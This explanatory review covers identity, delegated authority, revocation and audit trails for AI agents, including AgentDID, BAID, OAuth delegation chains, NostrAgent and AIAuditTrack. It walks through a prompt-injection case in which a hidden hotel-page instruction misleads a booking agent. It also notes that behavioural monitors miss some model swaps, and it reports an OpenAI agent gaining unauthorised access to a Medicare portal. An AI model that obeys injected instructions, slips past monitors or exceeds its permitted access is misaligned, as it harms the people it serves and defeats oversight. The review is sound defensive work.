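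These tests are good at catching an agent that has crashed or lost its place, but much worse at catching one that has changed. The laptop's new model could do the practice task, and it would produce the right hash if it had the transcript of the earlier conversation. An agent could even hand the practice task to another system and return the answer. Xu and colleagues define readiness entirely by what the other side can observe, so by their definition that agent would be ready.

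They tested a prototype on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Registering an identity took 15.37 seconds, averaged over 100 attempts. On the real network it would have cost about $0.88 at average prices for the year to November 2025. They then ran the whole procedure with between 1 and 50 pairs of agents at once. It took about 13.5 seconds regardless of the number of pairs. Checking the identity took about 6.5 seconds, the practice task took a similar time, and comparing conversations took less than a second.

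Most of the delay came from waiting for the blockchain and the language model. A delay this long is tolerable for booking a hotel but impractical for an agent that makes hundreds of small requests, unless it can reuse the result. Fifty pairs is also far fewer than the "millions of AI agents" in the question Xu and colleagues set out to answer.

The experiments measured speed and cost but did not test the system against attacks. Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that an attacker has only a negligible chance of success, but it assumes that the issuer does its job correctly. That job includes verifying which model the agent uses, by asking for fresh text and checking it for a *watermark*, a hidden pattern that the model leaves in its output. The paper reports no results for this step, and the prototype's issuer fills in a ready-made template and signs it.

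### Making the program the identity

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, object to identifying agents by their keys, because a thief who has an agent's key can run malicious code, sign the results and pass every check. In their system, BAID, an agent's identifier therefore includes a fingerprint of its program, along with a fingerprint of its settings and the ID of the user it belongs to.

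An agent that publishes a fingerprint of its program must also prove that the program now running matches it. BAID does this with a *zero-knowledge virtual machine* (zkVM), which runs a program and produces a mathematical proof that the output came from that code. The proof does not reveal the program's private inputs. The agent produces its proofs in three phases.

In the first phase, the program confirms that the registered user is present. It converts a new image of the user's face into a list of 128 numbers and compares it with a stored list:

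$$\frac{v_{\text{new}} \cdot v_{\text{stored}}}{\|v_{\text{new}}\|\,\|v_{\text{stored}}\|} \geq \tau$$

The left side measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match, and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable value. In the second phase, the program shows that the fingerprint of its current settings matches the one on the blockchain. In the third phase, which covers the work itself, each turn of the conversation gets its own proof. Each proof includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can drop or reorder turns without breaking the chain.

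Lin and colleagues timed all this on a machine with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory.

| Phase | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's face | 15.00 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Agent's settings | 31.35 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| Work, turn 1 | 40.14 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Work, turn 2 | 37.68 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Work, turn 3 | 38.29 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

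The hotel's longest check takes less than a tenth of a second, but the agent needs nearly three minutes of computing for a three-turn conversation. At the same rate per turn, a 20-turn booking would need about 13 minutes for the turns alone. Registration also costs more than in AgentDID. Lin and colleagues measured it at 507,763 units of *gas*, the blockchain's measure of work, which would come to about $7.70 at the prices Xu and colleagues used.

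BAID has two gaps that faster computers won't close. First, its proof about the user's face covers the comparison but not the camera. Unless the camera hardware has its own protection, someone who controlled the computer could feed in the stored list of numbers and get a perfect match. Second, the language model usually runs on someone else's server. BAID can use a technique called *zkTLS* to prove that a reply came from that server, such as OpenAI's, but it can't prove which model produced the reply. If the company replaced the model and kept the same address, the agent's fingerprint would not change.

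The evaluation, like AgentDID's, covered costs and speed but not attacks. Still, BAID would expose a substituted program, which the key-based schemes would not. An agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE) can offer similar evidence through attestation, which can also cover the model if it runs inside the TEE. The hotel then has to trust the maker of the processor.

### Watching for a change in behaviour

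Even if nobody can inspect a model directly, its behaviour may reveal that it has changed. Otsuka and colleagues define an agent's identity as the continuing match between what someone has declared the agent to be and what others observe it doing. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into a framework called ABCD, which stands for an algorithmic fingerprint, a behavioural fingerprint, a cryptographic identity and delegation from a human owner.

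The algorithmic fingerprint includes a hash of the model's weights, which the owner publishes at registration. Agents built from the same release share this hash, so it can identify a model but not an individual agent. Outsiders also can't recompute it later, because the weights stay secret. The framework therefore monitors things that outsiders can see, such as how quickly the agent responds and how often it refuses a request. It raises an alarm if any of these measures, $a$, moves too far from its usual value:

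$$|\text{observed}_a - \text{baseline}_a| > \tau_a$$

In the paper's worked example, a trading agent usually responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The tolerance $\tau$ is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. When the response time rises to 280 milliseconds, the difference of 80 triggers the alarm and the owner withdraws the agent's permission to trade. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that a change of 30 milliseconds would not trigger the alarm. Neither would a rise from 200 to 220, which they treat as a warning sign earlier in the paper.

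Ramil and colleagues prove that the framework detects a swapped model, provided the swap pushes at least one monitored measure beyond its tolerance. They acknowledge this condition but deny that it makes the argument circular, since they argue that anyone can test whether it holds in a given system. The framework's practical value depends on whether the condition holds for real attacks. The paper has no experiments that test this, and all its figures are invented for illustration.

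The choice of measures matters more than the threshold. A booking agent that began steering its owner towards hotels that paid it a commission would respond just as quickly and refuse just as rarely as before. To catch it, someone would have to monitor which hotels it chose, and that would mean collecting far more information about the traveller. Ramil and colleagues note that false alarms are also a problem, because a slow network can delay an agent's responses too.

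### Creating many identities, or dropping a bad one

An agent can honestly pass every identity check and still be one of a thousand that the same person created that morning. In a *Sybil attack*, someone creates many false identities to try to gain influence. For example, if a marketplace ranks agents by their ratings, a seller can create fake customers who all praise the same agent.

A little arithmetic shows how much this would take. Suppose an agent has $n$ honest ratings with an average of $m$ out of 100, and buyers want an average of at least 90. With $k$ fake ratings of 100, the condition is:

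$$\frac{nm + 100k}{n + k} \geq 90 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \geq \frac{n(90 - m)}{10}$$

An agent with a single honest rating of 80 needs one fake rating, while an agent with 50 ratings that average 80 needs 50. If every fake customer had to register an identity at AgentDID's estimated price of $0.88, those 50 registrations would cost $44.

Cheap identities also make it easy to escape a bad reputation. An agent that has cheated its customers can abandon its DID and return with a clean record under a new one. This is profitable whenever the gain from cheating is greater than the cost of a new registration plus the remaining value of the old reputation. A new agent has no reputation to lose. Buyers who understand this will distrust all newcomers, which hurts the honest ones.

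Ramil and colleagues title their third theorem "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", but explain that it covers only one agent posing as another. They rely on the registration fee to prevent mass creation of identities, which they expect it to make "prohibitively expensive". That is hard to reconcile with the AgentDID paper, which presents a price below one dollar as evidence that its system is practical. At $0.88 each, a thousand identities cost $880, which would not deter someone hoping to steal more. A fee high enough to stop an attacker would also keep out many honest agents.

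BAID ties each agent to a verified person. An approved institution checks the person's identity, and a zero-knowledge proof confirms this on the blockchain without revealing their name. One person can still register many agents, but they all belong to the same user ID, so a cheat who abandons an agent is still linked to its past. This is stronger protection than a fee, but it brings back an institution that decides who may take part. It also excludes agents that have no human owner, which some builders of decentralised agents would consider a defect.

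### Registries and ratings on ERC-8004

The ERC-8004 standard is a test case for identity and reputation in a system where anyone can register. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and consists of three registries on each blockchain that adopts it. The Identity Registry gives each agent an entry that links to a description of its services. The Reputation Registry holds feedback from customers, and the Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* describes the intended sequence, in which a customer consults the feedback and any independent checks, picks an agent, and leaves feedback when the job is finished.

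*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025, since updated) counts 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains up to 1 September 2026, 61% of them on BNB Chain. They came from 321,100 addresses, an average of about 1.7 registrations per address. Anyone can create as many addresses as they like, so the number of people behind these entries could be far smaller. Most entries also have no working agent behind them, as the earlier study of placeholders and mass-produced listings found.

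An entry in the Identity Registry is a token that its owner can transfer. A business that changes hands may want to keep its agent's record, for example. But a transfer can also cause identity drift, because someone with no record can buy an established entry and run different software behind it. An agent's description can also list entries on other blockchains as its own, and according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* these links are unverified. A dishonest agent could therefore claim a stranger's good record.

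The ratings are unreliable. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that on Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base, more than 98% of feedback records contain neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. Some of the reviewers may well be real customers, but a reader of the registry cannot tell which. On each of the three networks, one new rating with the maximum score is enough to lift the median rated agent above a threshold of 90, so the attacker in the arithmetic above usually needs a $k$ of only one.

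The Validation Registry might have made up for this, because an outsider's check is harder to fake than a customer's praise. But it was hardly in use when *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) appeared in April, so the dataset covers only identity and reputation.

*AgentValve* proposes limiting how much money a buyer can lose through misplaced trust. It objects that a buyer's agent may treat a global score of 95 out of 100 as permission to pay any amount, since nothing in the registry connects the score to a sum. Under its scheme, agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another. Fake identities can extend as much as they like among themselves, but this doesn't increase what honest agents have extended to the group. If honest agents had extended $50 in total, a thousand fakes could take no more than $50. The limit holds even if nobody knows which identities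 are fake, but an honest newcomer whom nobody trusts yet would also start with nothing.

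## On whose authority is an agent acting?

Once a hotel has recognised an agent, it still has to decide whether to let the agent into its booking system. Security engineers call the first step, checking who someone is, *authentication*, and the second, deciding what they may do, *authorisation*. But permission to use the booking system doesn't show who, if anyone, asked for this room on these dates, and the hotel needs to know that because somebody has to pay.

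When a person logs in to an account, a service can usually presume that they own it and want whatever they click on. TechRadar's *Who's really behind the login?*, an opinion piece by a manager at the identity company Digidentity, argues that agents make it necessary to ask separately who authorised an act, within what limits and for how long.

### Borrowing the traveller's login

The quickest way to let an agent book a hotel room is to give it the traveller's password. The hotel then sees only the traveller's account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it. If the traveller later disputes a booking, the hotel can't tell whether the traveller made it, the agent made it on instruction, or the agent made it by mistake.

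The password also gives the agent far more power than it needs for the job. The agent could cancel other reservations or spend the traveller's loyalty points, and the traveller would have to change the password to stop it. The alternative is *delegation*, in which the agent presents its own identity and proof that the traveller has given it limited permission.

### A limited permission, step by step

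The usual standard for this is OAuth, which is also used when someone gives one app permission to use their account on another. Suppose the traveller has an account with a travel site and wants to let an agent spend up to £500 on hotels until Friday.

1. The agent sends the traveller to the travel site's *authorisation server*, the system that issues permissions. The traveller logs in there, so the agent never sees the password.
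2. The server shows the traveller what the agent wants to do, and the traveller approves it.
3. The server gives the agent an *access token*, a signed file that names the traveller and the agent in separate fields. It also lists the permitted actions, known as the token's *scope*, and an expiry time.
4. The agent sends the token to the hotel with its booking request.
5. The hotel's software checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the scope covers the request. It refuses the booking if any check fails.

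A plain OAuth scope is a label such as "book hotels", so the £500 limit needs an extension that can carry more detailed conditions. A thief who copies an ordinary token can use it. Otsuka and colleagues describe a remedy called DPoP, in which the agent signs every request with a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key.

### Hiring another company's agent

Now suppose the traveller's agent hires a specialist agent from another company to find the room. The result is a *delegation chain*, the sequence of grants by which authority passes from a principal to an agent and on to further agents. Each grant may narrow the one before it but never widen it. If $S$ is the set of permitted actions, $L$ the spending limit and $T$ the expiry time, every new grant has to satisfy:

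$$S_{\text{new}} \subseteq S_{\text{old}}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} \leq L_{\text{old}}, \qquad T_{\text{new}} \leq T_{\text{old}}$$

The traveller's agent could let the specialist book one room in Springfield, Illinois, for up to £300 until Thursday. It could not authorise a £600 room, a flight or a booking on Saturday.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, propose a way to do this across companies. Their draft assumes that each company has its own authorisation server. If the specialist and the hotel both belong to a booking network, the procedure would run as follows:

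1. The traveller's agent asks the travel site's server for a narrower grant that names the specialist and the booking network.
2. The server checks that the agent's own token is still valid and allows delegation, that the new grant is no wider, and that the specialist is genuine. It should normally ask the traveller to approve as well, because the specialist is new, the task involves money and the grant crosses into another company's system.
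3. The server signs a record of the grant. The traveller's agent can sign it too, which prevents the server from inventing a grant and the agent from denying one.
4. The specialist takes the grant to the booking network's server, which checks the signatures and the limits and issues a token of its own.
5. The specialist sends this token to the hotel, with the record of the grant inside it.

The hotel now knows a good deal more than it would from a borrowed password, but not everything it might want to know.

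| Question | Can the hotel check it? |
|---|---|
| Did the booking network issue this token? | Yes, from the signature |
| Is the room within the £300 limit and the Thursday deadline? | Yes, by comparing the request with the grant |
| Which agents passed the permission on? | Yes, from the signed records |
| Did the traveller really allow £500? | Perhaps not, since the record begins with the grant to the specialist and the hotel may have to rely on the travel site for the rest |
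| How much of the £500 have other agents already spent? | No |
| Does the traveller want this hotel? | No |

The agents can overspend even if every grant obeys the rule. The traveller's agent could hire two specialists and give each of them the full £500 until Friday. Neither grant is wider than the original, but together the specialists could spend £1,000, so someone has to keep a running total. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a system called *Bounded Agents* does this by tracking budgets and past actions. But a running total only works if every hotel reports to whoever keeps it, which brings back some central record-keeping.

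Companies also have to agree on what counts as a narrower permission. A £300 limit is clearly narrower than a £500 one, but companies may disagree about whether a serviced apartment is a hotel. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that narrowing requires an agreed ordering of permissions, and that this ordering differs from one field to another.

OAuth as companies use it today gives weaker guarantees than Liu and colleagues' draft. Its *token exchange* procedure lets an agent swap one token for another and can record a list of the agents involved. *AIP* (2026), a rival proposal, therefore goes too far when it claims that the exchange leaves no record of the original chain. The better criticism is that listing the agents doesn't limit their permissions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can request and receive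 a token with wider permissions than an agent earlier in the chain had. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues knew of no deployed protocol that could prove, three or four links down a chain, which person had authorised which agent to do what.

### Withdrawing permission

On Wednesday the traveller cancels the trip and withdraws the agent's permission. The travel site can cancel the token it issued, but the specialist holds a token from another company. Unless the booking network receives notice of the cancellation, the specialist can still book a room until Thursday.

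Withdrawing one agent's authority can also cut off others. Sharif (2026) observes in *Agent Identity Framework* that OAuth revokes access for a registered application, not for the agents inside it. If a company runs a thousand agents under one registration, revoking access for one that misbehaves may cut off the other 999.

One remedy, used in *AgentCap* (2026), is for a service to check on every request that each grant in the chain is still valid, without relying on earlier checks. In *xChk* (2026), deleting an agent also deletes all the agents below it and their keys. This works for agents that the system has recorded as descendants, but a specialist registered only with another company would presumably not be deleted. Otsuka and colleagues describe a third method, CAEP, in which the server that issued a token immediately warns every service subscribed to its notices, but a hotel that hasn't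 subscribed won't receive the warning.

A specialist agent that works for several travellers should not lose all its permissions because one of them cancels. The access-control survey describes VERA, a system that withdraws a single link and keeps the agent's access as long as another valid chain supports it.

All these methods require the hotel to be in contact with someone else. If its connection is down, or a reply would take too long, it can still check a token's signature and expiry time, but not whether anyone has withdrawn the permission since the token was issued. The usual compromise is to make tokens expire quickly. With one-hour tokens, an agent that has lost its permission can keep using it for at most an hour, even at a hotel that never checks for cancellations. But an honest agent also has to renew its token every hour, and a long task fails if the server is unreachable when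 a renewal is due.

### Delegation without a registry

In *NostrAgent*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) try to do without authorisation servers. They build their system on Nostr, a network of independent servers, called *relays*, that store and forward signed messages. Nobody has to register. The traveller creates a pair of keys, signs a grant to the agent and publishes it on several relays. The agent then signs and publishes a narrower grant to the specialist.

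A hotel that receives a request works back from the specialist's grant to the traveller's and checks seven things at each link:

- The new grant has no capabilities that the old one lacked.
- It covers no additional resources, such as other hotels.
- It allows no additional actions.
- The chain is no longer than its permitted length.
- The new grant expires no later than the old one.
- The agent that received the old grant is the one that signed the new one.
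- The chain doesn't loop back on itself.

To withdraw a grant, the traveller publishes a new version of it marked as revoked. Anyone who then follows the chain finds the revoked grant and rejects every grant below it, including the specialist's.

The checks are fast. On a prototype, verifying a chain of four grants took a median of 0.062 milliseconds, or about 0.015 milliseconds per link. A revocation took a median of 337 milliseconds to appear on all three relays of a local test network. But the verification time assumes a hotel that already has copies of the grants and checks them offline, and such a hotel would miss a new revocation however quickly the relays published it.

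Larsen and Moghaddam also examined 19 ways in which the system might fail. It passed practical tests for 17 of them. For the eighteenth, the loss of data from several relays, they estimated the risk mathematically. They concede the last one. Relays don't compare their contents, so someone who controls a key can publish one version of a grant on some relays and a contradictory version on others without being detected by the system. A hotel that consults only one relay might therefore see a grant that still appears valid after the traveller has withdrawn it. Consulting several relays makes this less likely.

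The worked example shows two further weaknesses. First, none of the seven checks concerns money. A label such as "spend up to £500" wouldn't help, because software that only compares labels would not recognise "spend up to £300" as a smaller permission. Second, NostrAgent treats an empty list of resources as "no restriction". If the traveller allows only hotels in Illinois but the traveller's agent leaves the list blank, the specialist could pass on permission for a hotel in Massachusetts. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge this risk and advise filling in the list at every link.

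If a thief steals an agent's key, the traveller can switch the agent to a replacement key that the traveller committed to in advance. The thief can't switch the agent to another key, but by default the stolen key keeps working for another hour while news of the change spreads. In Larsen and Moghaddam's own test, the change didn't preserve the grants made with the old key, although they say at one point that it does. The agent would therefore have to issue the specialist's grant again.

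| | OAuth as used today | Liu and colleagues' draft | NostrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues a grant? | An authorisation server | An authorisation server, with an optional signature from the agent | Whoever is passing on the authority |
| Who checks that it is narrower? | The server, if anyone | The servers | Whoever receives the request |
| What does another company's agent need? | A prior arrangement between the companies' servers | Servers that accept each other's signatures | Only a key, though the hotel must decide whose keys to trust |
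| How mature is it? | In wide use | A draft that expires in December 2026 | A prototype |

Related work on OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, also keeps the central server. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) was an early proposal to extend the standard to agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard fields for an agent's identity and its delegation chain.

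OAuth is the better choice if the companies already have agreements with one another. Even *AIP*, which aims to improve on OAuth, recommends it within a single organisation's systems, because the software is mature and engineers understand its security well. NostrAgent is more useful when the hotel has never heard of the specialist's company. Larsen and Moghaddam did not measure NostrAgent against a combination of existing systems, so there is no evidence yet that it works better in practice. The hotel also can't learn from the traveller's key who the traveller is or whether they can pay.

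### A valid token and a misled agent

Suppose the specialist reads a hotel's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore all other hotels and book the £290 non-refundable suite. This is *prompt injection*, the same kind of attack as the malicious restaurant comment in OpenAI's example. If the specialist follows the instruction, the booking passes every check, because the suite is in Springfield, it costs less than £300 and the booking arrives before Thursday.

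The token is valid because the traveller granted the permission, but they did so before anyone had chosen a hotel, and the token covers every room that meets the conditions. The traveller wanted one sensible choice from that set, and nothing in the token shows which rooms would be sensible. A stricter token could exclude more bad choices, but to exclude all of them the traveller would have to name the room, which would leave the agent little to decide.

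Better cryptography doesn't solve the problem of hijacked agents. Otsuka and colleagues note that a hijacked agent's credentials remain valid throughout the attack. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs wouldn't expose the attack either, because it changes only what the agent reads and leaves its code and permission intact.

The traveller could approve each booking separately. South describes a standard called CIBA that sends the request to the user's phone, so the agent can ask for approval hours after the user has gone offline. But South also expects people to face thousands of such requests and start approving them by reflex. And if the misled agent writes the description shown on the phone, it may present the suite as a bargain.

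IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), another draft, would send the principal's original intention along with the permission. If the traveller had asked for "the cheapest room near the station", the hotel's software might flag that a £290 suite doesn't fit. The original request would help much less if it had been for "somewhere nice". Someone or something also has to judge whether the booking matches the request, and if another language model does this, an attacker can try to mislead it too.

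A misled agent can do more harm if it has several permissions that are harmless separately. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read documents and send emails. An ordinary token doesn't forbid using both permissions to send a confidential document to a stranger. A system that records the agent's earlier actions can block that sequence, but it would not stop the suite booking, which is a single permitted act.

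Narrow permissions are still worth having because they limit the damage. The hidden instruction can cost the traveller at most £300, whereas an agent with the traveller's password could spend all the credit stored in the account.

### When the principal is gone

If the traveller dies on Wednesday, the agents can still book a room until their permissions expire on Friday, because the hotel doesn't check whether the traveller is alive. The problem then ends by itself, but it doesn't for an agent that trades from its own wallet on a blockchain.

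*Agent Inheritance Protocol* considers what might happen to such agents. The paper is speculative design, inventing a future standard to explore the problems that standard would cause. It starts from the premise that a principal can disappear. A person may die or lose the keys that control the agent, or the members of an online organisation may stop taking part. The agent carries on as before, but nobody notices or corrects any drift in its behaviour. The paper calls these agents *feralised*, by analogy with domestic animals that have gone wild.

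The invented standard, dated 20 February 2035, requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. Once a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If nobody does, registered humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent becomes common property.

The paper then describes ways to attack its own proposal. Someone could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take the agent, or hide a real death and keep collecting the agent's earnings. An heir to a valuable agent would have a motive for murder. More witnesses, longer delays and a chance for the owner to prove they are alive would help, but each safeguard brings back an institution that the blockchain's designers wanted to do without. In the last attack, the agent hires people to pass the identity checks for an invented human, names that human as its heir and in effect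 inherits itself.

These scenarios were developed partly in dialogue with language models, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Part of the paper's invented standard has a real precedent in ERC-7878, a proposal that lets the owner of blockchain tokens record a will, appoint executors and pass the tokens on after a waiting period. Tokens sit in a wallet during that period, but an agent would keep making deals without an owner. The invented standard would also be voluntary, so a developer who wanted an agent without an owner could leave it out.

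## Can an agent's actions be reconstructed afterwards?

The traveller comes home and finds a £290 non-refundable suite on the bill. The hotel accepted the booking because the specialist agent had a valid token, but the token doesn't show why the agent made it. An investigator would want to know which agent acted, what instruction it was following, what it had read before booking, and what happened as a result.

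McMullen argues in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that because the models behave unpredictably, nobody can infer what an agent did from what it was supposed to do. She wants every step to leave a signed record that an auditor can check without relying on the agent or its supplier. She is right about the problem, but she has a commercial interest in the remedy because she runs a company that sells security software for agents.

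Who has the evidence depends on who runs the agent.

| What the investigator needs | One company runs the agent | Agents of several companies share the task | The agent runs on a blockchain and protected hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted | The operator's account records | Each company can identify its own agent | A key or an address, perhaps with no known person behind it |
| Its instruction | The operator's record of the chat | The first company has the traveller's request, and the others have only the messages they received | Perhaps nobody outside the protected hardware |
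| What it read | The operator, if it saved the pages or screenshots | Each company, for its own agent | Perhaps nobody, unless the agent saves its inputs elsewhere |
| What followed | The operator has the agent's actions and the hotel has the booking | The hotel has the booking, but nobody has the whole sequence | The ledger has the payment and the hotel has the booking |

If the agent runs on the traveller's own computer, the traveller has most of the records and has a reason to edit them when asking for a refund.

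Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *AIAuditTrack* that the operators of AI applications each store their own records, which makes it hard to assemble credible evidence after an accident. One solution is to make every agent report to the same place. McMullen describes a "control tower" in the United Arab Emirates that logs the actions and reasoning of every federal AI agent for continuous audit. A government can require this of its own departments, but it would struggle to impose it on an agent that a stranger has launched on a blockchain.

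### A log that reveals tampering

If the specialist's company keeps the only log of the booking, the traveller has to trust that nobody has edited it. A *tamper-evident log* reduces the need for trust by linking each entry to the one before:

1. The agent's software writes down what has just happened and when.
2. It adds the *digest*, or hash, of the previous entry.
3. It computes a digest of the new entry, including the old digest, and signs it with a private key.

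If $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of text, the new digest is:

$$d_i = H(e_i \,\|\, d_{i-1})$$

For the suite, the log might look like this, with invented four-character digests in place of real ones, which are much longer.

| Entry | Text | Previous digest | New digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02. Instruction received: one room in Springfield, Illinois, up to £300 | none | 7c1e |
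| 2 | 10:05. Hotel offers a room at £120 and a suite at £290 | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 10:06. Suite booked at £290 | b940 | 2fa8 |

Suppose the company deletes a £120 room from entry 2 to hide that its agent passed it up. The digest of entry 2 changes to, say, 51d3. But entry 3 still contains the old digest, b940, so anyone who recomputes the digests can see that something has changed. Removing entry 2 altogether would also leave a mismatch.

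The company has the signing key, however, so it could rewrite entry 3 as well and sign both entries again, producing a consistent log. The company could also drop entry 3 and leave a valid log with two entries. To catch either change, somebody outside the company must already have a copy of the last digest, 2fa8. The company's software could send the digest to the hotel or publish it on a blockchain as soon as the agent makes the booking. This reveals nothing about the trip, provided each entry includes a random number. Without one, an outsider could try likely entries until one produced the right digest.

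Even then, the log shows only that nobody has changed it since the digest went out. All the digests would still match if the software had falsely written at 10:05 that the hotel offered only the suite, or if it had never recorded the offers.

The hotel's log could expose such a gap, because it should contain the £120 offer. An investigator who compared the two logs would see that they disagree, but might not know which is correct. This comparison fails if the two companies agree to leave something out, or if the important information came from a web page whose owner kept no copy of what it displayed at 10:05.

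### Running the model again

If the log contains the instruction and the web page, it may seem easy to give both to the same model and see whether it books the suite again. But a language model usually chooses each word, or part of a word, at random from a weighted list of candidates. A small difference early in its reasoning can lead to another hotel. If the model would book the suite on one run in five, the chance that ten new runs would never produce that booking is:

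$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

So even after ten runs, there would be an 11% chance of wrongly concluding that the model doesn't do this.

Turning off the random choice helps, but it doesn't guarantee the same answer, because computers round their numbers, and rounding can make a total depend on the order of addition. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. The chips that run large models may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests they are handling. This usually doesn't change the answer, but it can when two words are almost equally likely. The company that hosts the model may also have replaced it since the booking.

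Re-running the model can still show what tends to cause a decision. Suppose the investigator runs the model 100 times with the web page as it was and 100 times with the hidden instruction removed. If the model books the suite 60 times in the first set and twice in the second, the hidden instruction very probably mattered. But this assumes that the page in the log is the one the agent read.

### Proving what the agent computed

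Attestation can supply part of this missing link. A program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) can sign a digest of each input together with a digest of its output, and the attestation shows which program signed them. If the model also runs in the TEE, the investigator has evidence that this model received this page and produced this booking. The program runs at close to its normal speed, but the investigator has to trust the maker of the processor.

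A cryptographic proof of computation removes the need for that trust, at a much higher price. BAID's proofs took about 40 seconds for each turn of a conversation, and they left out the language model's own calculations, which are enormous. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one), so a reply of 500 tokens takes:

$$2 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 500 = 8 \text{ trillion operations}$$

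A complete proof has to cover all of them, so it is a poor choice for routine bookings. An operator could instead save the inputs and random choices, publish a digest of them at the time, and produce a proof only if somebody disputes the decision. This works only if the proving software can exactly repeat the arithmetic used in the original run.

With either method, somebody still has to keep the web page, because nobody can recover a page from its digest. Neither method would explain why the model preferred the suite. The methods would help most in a dispute over whether the company had swapped the model or altered the output.

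### AIAuditTrack

Luo and colleagues designed AIAuditTrack to link the logs of different operators. Every agent, model or tool in the system has a decentralised identifier (DID) on a blockchain. An attached file lists the owner or operator, the version, any certified abilities and a risk level.

When a user sets a task, a central authority issues a task number. The first agent passes this number to every other agent it calls, and each of them records its own interactions on the blockchain under the same number. Each record in the prototype lists the caller, the recipient, the task number, the type of action, a digest of the exchange and the time.

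After an accident, the software collects all the records with that task number and maps which agent called which. For the suite, the map would run from the traveller's agent to the specialist to the hotel's agent. An auditor can trace it back from the booking, compare both sides' records of each call, and look up who is responsible for each agent.

The system then raises the risk level of the agents that dealt with the culprit, by smaller amounts the further away they are. Luo and colleagues name the inputs to this calculation but don't give a formula. The formula matters because a hotel's agent that answered every question honestly shouldn't lose business just because it once had a bad customer.

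Luo and colleagues tested the design in simulation. They tested the credentials by trying to forge one, use another agent's, resubmit an intercepted one and use one that had been withdrawn. They tested the audit trail with scripts that passed tasks along a line of four nodes, or through two branches that later rejoined, while some nodes broke off, altered information or failed to report. AIAuditTrack scored 100% on all six measures, including tracing faults to the node responsible.

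The researchers do not report how many trials this involved. After $n$ trials without a failure, the highest failure rate $p$ still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Ten perfect trials would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. The researchers also planted the faults themselves, in a network where every participant had registered, and they leave trials on real agent platforms to future work.

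In the case of the suite, AIAuditTrack would probably trace the fault to the wrong party. An ordinary web page has no DID and sends no records to the system, so the trail would end at the specialist, although the hidden instruction came from the page. The blockchain would hold only a digest of the agents' messages. If both companies had deleted their transcripts, an auditor could establish when the agents had been in contact, but not what they had agreed. The record of contacts is permanent, which could compromise the privacy of a traveller whose agent had contacted a clinic, for example.

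Luo and colleagues also estimated whether a blockchain could handle the volume of records. They assumed 100 requests a day from each of DeepSeek's 22 million daily users or OpenAI's 120 million, which comes to about 25,000 records a second for DeepSeek and 139,000 for OpenAI. Qubic, a fast blockchain, has reached a peak of 15.5 million transactions a second, at least 110 times as many. But they built their prototype on a different blockchain, Sui, and did not measure its speed under such a load. The estimate also assumes one record per request. If each request led an agent to make 100 recorded calls to other agents and tools, the load at OpenAI's scale would take up nearly all of Qubic's peak capacity.

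Although the design uses a blockchain, it also depends on a single authority to approve credentials and issue task numbers. That may be acceptable in exchange for a complete record, but the agents that most need auditing are the least likely to register.

### Two incidents at OpenAI

Two incidents at OpenAI in June 2026 show how slow discovery can be even when one company runs the agent and has the records.

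In the first, OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research public spending on medicine. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States, the date some reports give), the agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and reached files that were not public. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

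Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

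OpenAI said it took four weeks to report the incident after finding it because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It later apologised and announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government opened its own investigation, which would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

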